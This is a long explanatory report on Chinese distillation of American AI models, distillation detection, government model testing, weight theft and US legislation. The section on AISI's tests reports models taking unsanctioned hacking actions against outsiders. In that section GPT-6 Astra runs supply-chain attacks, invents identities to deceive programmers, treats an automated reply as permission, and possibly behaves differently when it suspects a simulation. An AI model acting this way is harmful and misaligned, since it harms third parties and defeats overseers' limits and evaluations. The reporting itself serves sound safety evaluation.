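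The records would be stronger evidence of who sent the requests than of what happened to the answers, because a rival might also buy a competitor's answers to measure its own progress. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build systems for developing models. If so, Anthropic may have seen the copiers' code, which could help show how they used the answers, but it hasn't published any of it.

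The American agencies' advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several of the 12 didn't exist by mid-2025, let alone when DeepSeek released R1 and V3.

| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
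| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Perhaps the agencies also meant later versions. NIST, the US standards agency, tested two of these, R1-0528 and V3.1, which came out in May and August 2025. Including them would explain some of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than both and appeared after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have merged records from different periods. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, since older models such as GPT-4o are also on the list, but it is a bad sign that one of the few details outsiders can check is wrong.

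The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 is also hard to assess. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) confirms that the company shut off access for everyone that month. Moonshot released K3 in July. Unless access resumed in time, Moonshot had less than two weeks to collect the data. At Alibaba's peak rate, it could have collected millions of exchanges in that time, so the claim isn't impossible. But in the ten-day example in Anthropic's own report, the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and the report describes only Zhipu as trying to copy Fable.

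Moonshot also allegedly trained on the outputs of gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows commercial use. Anyone can run that model themselves, so its inclusion in the list is weak evidence of fraud. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run, and the agencies offer no estimate of their own. They also say that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, but SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and the agencies publish no direct evidence for it.

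### Testing a model's parentage

Most of the accused companies publish the weights of at least some of their models, so researchers don't need permission to look for signs that those models were trained on another model's outputs. The simplest test compares two models' answers, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that such tests aren't always reliable. Two models may give similar answers because both learned from the same web pages, which now include a lot of text written by ChatGPT.

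*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses an easier comparison, between a student model and an earlier version of itself. The test measures how much the probability the student assigns to a candidate teacher's answers has risen since the earlier version. Suppose the older version gave one of Claude's answers a log-probability of −55 and the new version gives it −40, a rise of 15. If a comparable answer from GPT has gone from −46 to −42, a rise of only 4, Claude is the more likely teacher. One answer isn't enough evidence, so the researchers repeat the comparison on many answers and calculate whether the difference could be due to chance.

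The result depends on which models the tester suspects of being the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that one earlier method always attributes an answer to one of the candidates, even when none of them was the teacher. Candidates may also have learned from one another. If a Chinese model trained on the outputs of a second Chinese model that had trained on Claude's, a test might find a trace of Claude in the first model even though its developer never queried Claude.

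*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) suggests that tests can also identify, to some extent, which model taught another to reason. It examined a student model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Sentences typical of the teacher fitted the real teacher much better than a false one. The researchers knew the teacher in advance, which they would not with Kimi or Qwen.

"Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers, found that Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 behaved in ways consistent with training on the hidden reasoning of American models. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed in The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* that there was "no proof" and that the team had only asked the models questions.

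A watermark could provide much stronger evidence. Krishna's group planted wrong answers in 2019, but a developer can instead hide a statistical pattern in a model's wording. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether such a pattern, designed to identify text from stolen weights, would survive distillation. The researchers had two watermarked teachers continue 40,000 pieces of web text and trained students on the results. They detected the watermark in 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked teachers, so a rate near 80% in a suspected model's texts would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

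A watermark works only if it was already in the answers when the copier collected them, so it can't settle old accusations. Distilling several teacher models, or training the student model further, might also weaken it. Anthropic mentions no watermark in its account of the campaigns, though a developer that had one might keep it secret so that copiers wouldn't know what to look for.

### Copying in the open

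Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) gives several examples.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

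These documents show that distillation of American models is common and that the people doing it weren't ashamed. They don't confirm the accounts of fake identities and stolen credit cards. A project with 5,000 answers is about 30,000 times smaller than the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

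A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official said Washington considered large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot's denial fits the second view, but a developer can use both a better architecture and distilled training data.

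American companies also train on rivals' work. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so the start-up did not need the false accounts that Anthropic complains about.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety tests. A request that measures a competitor's model can look the same as one that collects its answers. In this case Anthropic knew which company held the accounts, so it could close them.

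### When copying gets harder

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that defences against distillation were slowing some Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, that month but hadn't. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, as The Business Times reports.

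This is some evidence that distillation mattered, because a company that gained little from American models' answers wouldn't fall behind when it lost them. But the sources are anonymous, and the companies are also short of chips. A new American rule on renting computing power abroad took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay to a model due that month, although older limits on chips might. The person who spoke about Z.AI expected the new rule to push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later.

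For Moonshot, the shortage of computing power may matter more than the safeguards against copying. It rents most of its computing power overseas and usually releases a major model every six months. If it loses that supply entirely, it expects to take a year or more between releases, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Because that estimate is about chips, the safeguards can't be credited with the whole delay.

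Z.AI released GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was late. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times larger. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI can still make progress through its own engineering when answers from American models are harder to get.

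## Governments as examiners and spies, from 2023

Governments run some of the independent tests that could check a claim like Z.AI's. They want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers, and how advanced a rival country's models are. Their own departments also use models and need to know what they are buying. An intelligence service may also want a foreign model's weights, because it could then run the model without the developer seeing its queries.

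Departments of the same government can disagree about the same AI company. According to Qiaeru (2026), a personal blog, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 because the company wouldn't let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department tests Anthropic's models, said "we trust Anthropic", and two days later the Pentagon repeated its label.

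### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month within NIST, its standards agency. The British institute says it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. When it published its first technical results that May, it identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers couldn't tell which company's model had produced which results. Later that year, the two institutes named the models they tested together, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

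The US institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In June the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. CAISI still tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, but its tasks now include comparing American models with those of "adversaries" and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

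CAISI later renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and that experts from other parts of government can take part. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. When a model refuses to plan an attack, testers can't tell whether it is capable of planning one, which matters if someone later jailbreaks or steals the model.

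By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The public has seen only a handful of the results. Withholding the rest keeps trade secrets and dangerous details private, but outsiders can't check whether an American developer fixed what CAISI found. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help evaluate models that federal agencies are thinking of buying.

### A practice attack, then a harder one

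AISI publishes more, including success rates, computing budgets and much of its testing software. Its hacking tests show how quickly an examiner can run out of tests that are hard enough. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI gave Anthropic's model in April 2026. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

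Such a task tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is a better comparison because it includes progress made in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

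The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test couldn't show much about how well it can attack the equipment itself.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. It has stronger protections, and its builders didn't deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*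 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are low prices for this kind of work, but a mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network, whereas a company's security staff would have had those hours to notice the intrusion. The NCSC's Peter Haigh called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

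### The examiner's own accident

In December 2025 the UK government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Eight months later AISI disclosed that models had attacked outsiders during one of its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

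AISI had told the models to break into three connected simulated networks and had listed several systems they must leave alone. It had given them live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers. Each of these choices made the test more realistic, but together they removed most of the safeguards that would have kept a mistake within the test. OpenAI says two of the 19 actions involved its model.

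AISI then looked for the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this time other language models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. AISI asked Astra to complete a hacking test and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install.

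GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive programmers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, complete attacks still occurred occasionally.

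OpenAI, by contrast, calls Astra better aligned than Sol, and reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. Both results could be right, because most programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, unlike a hacking test. Completing an attack also takes skill, so Sol's lower figure may partly reflect failed attempts. But skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity of other kinds. AISI's main doubt about its result is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

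Models can also learn about the people testing them. In another experiment, an AI agent inside one of AISI's sealed test environments identified the institute and a member of its staff, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### CAISI grades DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. After it evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", as NIST reported. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

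In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and compared it with three American models (CAISI, 2026). The pattern appears in six of the nine benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks (CAISI's own selection) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate from a sample) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (CAISI's, not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
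| Abstract puzzles (ARC Prize, not fully public) | 79% | 63% | Not reported | 46% |
| Repairing software (public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| **Overall score** | **1,260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

CAISI calculates the overall score with a method that examiners use for school tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

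p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the same curve as in the logistic regressions that researchers copied in 2016. The program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures, then converts θ to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 scored closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, and CAISI put the Chinese lag at eight months. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 looked about as capable as models only two months old.

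CAISI has orders to promote American AI, so it has an interest in that difference. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, so choosing or weighting the subjects differently could have produced a smaller gap. Two of the tests with the largest gaps are CAISI's own, and nobody outside the agency can inspect the private one.

Several facts count in CAISI's favour. It chose its tests before it saw the results. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. The gap also appears in the abstract puzzles, which come from a foundation outside the government. The public tests may be too easy to show a real difference, since models that score 90% and 97% have little room left to differ.

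CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 that July with help from UK AISI, and tested only its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

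| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6 did in AISI's April test. Opus 4.6 was released five months before K3. A separate AISI study of open-weight models estimated a similar lag in hacking ability, of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

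The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off but found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the gap may be smaller in practice than in the table, because an American service would block requests that K3 would accept. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and didn't name the leading American models, which makes the averages hard to check.

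British participation makes the K3 results more credible, although Britain is a close ally. Non-government estimates of the gap are roughly similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites estimates of three to six months from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI, and suggests the gap could grow to nine. CAISI's estimate of eight months is toward the high end of this range.

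The US government wants the measurement partly because Americans already use these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in use across the American economy. It compared them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and then took years to remove. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect some of the ways Chinese models differ. Even a precise score may not settle much, because when Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be large enough, nobody had a clear answer.

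### What Chinese bodies publish

Chinese authorities have written a good deal about AI risks in general. In September 2026 a national standards committee, supervised by the country's internet regulator, published a new version of its safety framework. It warns that models may deceive their evaluators, hide abilities or acquire resources without permission, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The framework gives no scores for American models.

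The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's comparisons is a risk analysis published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It covered both American and Chinese models, and the lab concluded that none had crossed its "red lines" for severe danger. Chinese testers have a harder job than CAISI because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in mainland China or publish the weights of their best ones.

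Tests by foreign governments also fill a gap in what Chinese companies disclose. Arab48 reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had them by launch. The firm stresses that companies may have run tests without publishing them.

### The European Union can demand access

The British and American institutes rely on agreements that a developer can abandon, but the European Commission has had a stronger power since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on the European market when the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the law. The office can also investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union by evaluating a model, for example after a formal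 alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The Commission can require access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR has no comparable power over a developer that withholds records.

Article 92 doesn't require companies to submit every model for testing before release, so the Commission might not start testing a model until people have been using it for months. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. For now, the detailed public results come from institutes that depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

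### Stealing the weights

A government that can't get access by agreement or by law may try to steal the model's weights, which would give it the whole model, not just the skills that distillation can copy.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sorts them into nine groups. An attacker might run hostile code on the developer's machines, use stolen passwords, bypass file permissions, enter a building, tamper with a supplier's product, or recruit or threaten an employee. The list also includes methods specific to AI, such as extracting a model through its API. A developer that blocks most of the 38 may still lose its weights through one of the others, so RAND proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

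| Security level | Should probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
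| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that no developer could reach level 5 with existing technology, and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies. Specialists set the levels by judgement, because a billion-dollar attack can't be run as an experiment. More immediately, RAND advised keeping the weights on fewer machines and giving fewer people access to them.

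The size of a model's weights helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could send it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, and someone might notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was strengthening the protection and encryption of its weights as part of new controls for its more capable models.

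The best-known prosecution was that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. They could have helped a competitor build the systems needed to train a frontier model, but they didn't include any model's weights. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

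The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read discussions about OpenAI's technology on an employees' forum the year before. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Also in 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. None of these cases shows a state taking a frontier model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because a spy would keep quiet and the developer might never find out.

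State-backed hackers also misuse commercial models in the ordinary way, as customers, to help with their attacks.

### Agencies that repair flaws and use them

The NSA defends American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Britain's NCSC, which helped AISI with Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic spying agency. When such an agency finds an unknown flaw in software, it can tell the maker, which protects all the software's users, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets that run the same software.

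Both governments have a formal procedure for making this choice. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how valuable the ones it kept secret were. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and had told Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool. Microsoft released a repair that March. In May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw against computers without the repair, including some in British hospitals.

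Keeping a software flaw secret is useful to an agency until someone else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of remaining secret for five years. AI could raise the rate. During a test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. If widely available models raised the yearly rate of discovery to a hypothetical 40%, the chance of a flaw staying secret for five years would fall to about 8%. An agency would then have more reason to disclose a flaw early, but also to use it quickly.

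Pre-release testing could give an agency a head start in finding software flaws. CAISI's agreements allow classified tests of models without safeguards, and the taskforce of government experts that the US institute formed in 2024 included the NSA. These facts don't show that the NSA has used a test to collect flaws for its own operations. But an agency with early access to a model that can find unknown flaws would have a strong incentive to do so, and the public would be unlikely to hear about it.

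Governments face the same choice over flaws in the models themselves. A jailbreak or hidden instruction that worked on a foreign ministry's assistant might let a spy read the ministry's documents. But attacks often work on several companies' models, so an agency that kept one secret would probably leave its own government's assistants exposed too. AISI, which is part of Britain's science ministry, not GCHQ, has been fairly open about such flaws. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems, which GCHQ might have preferred to keep secret.

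## Washington and Beijing make copying a matter of state, 2026

An American court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing files from Google, but it is much less clear which law, if any, stops a company from collecting millions of a model's answers and training a rival model on them. American developers can close the accounts they catch doing this, but the companies they accuse are in China. In 2026 the US government began to treat the copying as a threat to national security.

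### Why existing law fits badly

Copyright is probably the weakest claim, because a chatbot's answers have no human author and may belong to nobody. The developer owns the copyright in its program code, but someone who collects answers doesn't copy the code. Even if a court protected the answers, the copier could plead fair use. Developers rely on the same defence when authors sue them, so a developer that defeated it would be helping those authors.

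Breach of contract is easier to argue, but only against the customer who accepted the terms, and that customer may be a reseller. The developer could sue the company that trained on the model's answers for inducing the reseller to break the contract, but it would have to prove that the company knew about the terms and then collect the damages abroad.

A trade-secret claim doesn't depend on a contract. Federal law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get that information. Using fake accounts fits that description well. But any customer can read a model's answers, and the law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. The hidden chain of thought is a better candidate for protection because developers keep it from customers. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, points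 out that the developer also has to connect the copied answers to abilities the rival model gained.

A company that uses false identities to get round a ban on Chinese customers seems to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law on unauthorised access. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people allowed to view information on a computer don't break this law merely by doing so for a forbidden purpose. The ruling would probably protect a paying customer who gave his real name and then trained a model on the answers. It would offer less protection to one who lied to get access, though prosecutors would still have trouble bringing him to court from China. Researchers, too, have reason to hope that judges keep reading the law narrowly, since a broad reading could cover many of their tests.

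Export controls cover advanced chips but not the answers that models running on those chips produce. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, calls this a loophole, because a Chinese developer can distil an American model instead of training its own. Distillation reduces the need for chips, but the developer still needs them to train a base model good enough to learn from the American model's answers, and then to train it on those answers.

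### From a memo to a threat of sanctions

On 23 April 2026 the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes it as the first major American response to the developers' complaints. In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. The office does not name any companies (Defense One, 2026).

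In the memo, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, promised to tell American developers what the government knew about the campaigns, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" against the copiers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, welcomes the memo but says it leaves out chip exports, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and any specific penalty.

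Diplomacy may explain some of this vagueness. The memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. But the government was more direct in private. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

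In June Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List.

The government apparently hadn't carried out that threat by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging it to put the accused companies on the Entity List. The United States had already listed two of them for other reasons, SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military. Anthropic accuses both of distilling Claude after they were listed, which suggests that a listing alone doesn't prevent distillation.

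### What the model theft act would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to none.

1. **Assessment.** Within 180 days the Commerce Department decides which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold access to fraudulent accounts.
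2. **A public list.** The department names the attackers on its website for up to five years.
3. **The Entity List.** Within 210 days a committee of several agencies votes on whether to restrict American exports to the companies and to affiliates in which they own at least half.
4. **Sanctions.** The president may freeze the attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

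The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June, seems to limit the vote in step 3 to attacks after the assessment. If so, a company that stopped its attacks by then would avoid the vote, though the president could still freeze its property for earlier attacks.

The bill covers extraction from a closed American model to build or improve another model if the copier bypasses access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Breaking the terms requires no deception. A company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a harmless translation model could still count as an attacker if the developer's terms forbid it. Because developers write those terms and can change them, they would help decide whom the government punishes.

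The bill also applies well beyond China, because its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts such an attack, wherever they live. A doctoral student in Zurich who fine-tuned a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would fit the definition. The Stanford group that made Alpaca would mostly fall outside it, because the bill exempts Americans. The government would probably not freeze a student's bank account, but a university's lawyers might still forbid the project.

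Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing and concentration on particular skills, or from the coordinated use of several accounts. These are reasonable signs of copying, but a large safety test can produce them too, since a tester may send thousands of questions about hacking just before publishing her own model. The bill exempts training that the developer has authorised, which protects researchers the developer already favours.

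*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives some experts' suggestions for narrowing the bill. It would cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, explicitly protect open-source work and safety research, and require the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation. Requiring fraud would exclude the honest translation company, and also the student in Zurich if he had used his own name. Publishing the evidence would be harder under the June text, which forbids the Commerce Department to disclose a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. A developer could therefore keep its evidence secret even after the government had published the name of whoever it accused.

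The act hasn't become law. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost about $35 million through 2031, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Huizenga tried to attach it to another bill in June. In early December congressional leaders agreed to include three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment in the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* doesn't name the model theft act among them. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress takes over on 3 January, so Huizenga may have to reintroduce the act.

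Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed four bills on Chinese technology in August. One would require a yearly report on China's AI, including attempts to acquire intellectual property illegally, and another would extend the time limit for export-control cases from five years to ten, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. As the newspaper describes them, none of the bills creates a penalty for distillation.

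A House bill from October would have NIST define a distillation attack, distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open models, and write voluntary standards for preventing attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes one sponsor, Pat Harrigan, who worries that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind while copying American work for 5 to 10% of the cost. That idea is in tension with the case for chip controls, which assumes that Chinese companies would invest more if they could get the chips.

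### The chip rule and the limits on copying

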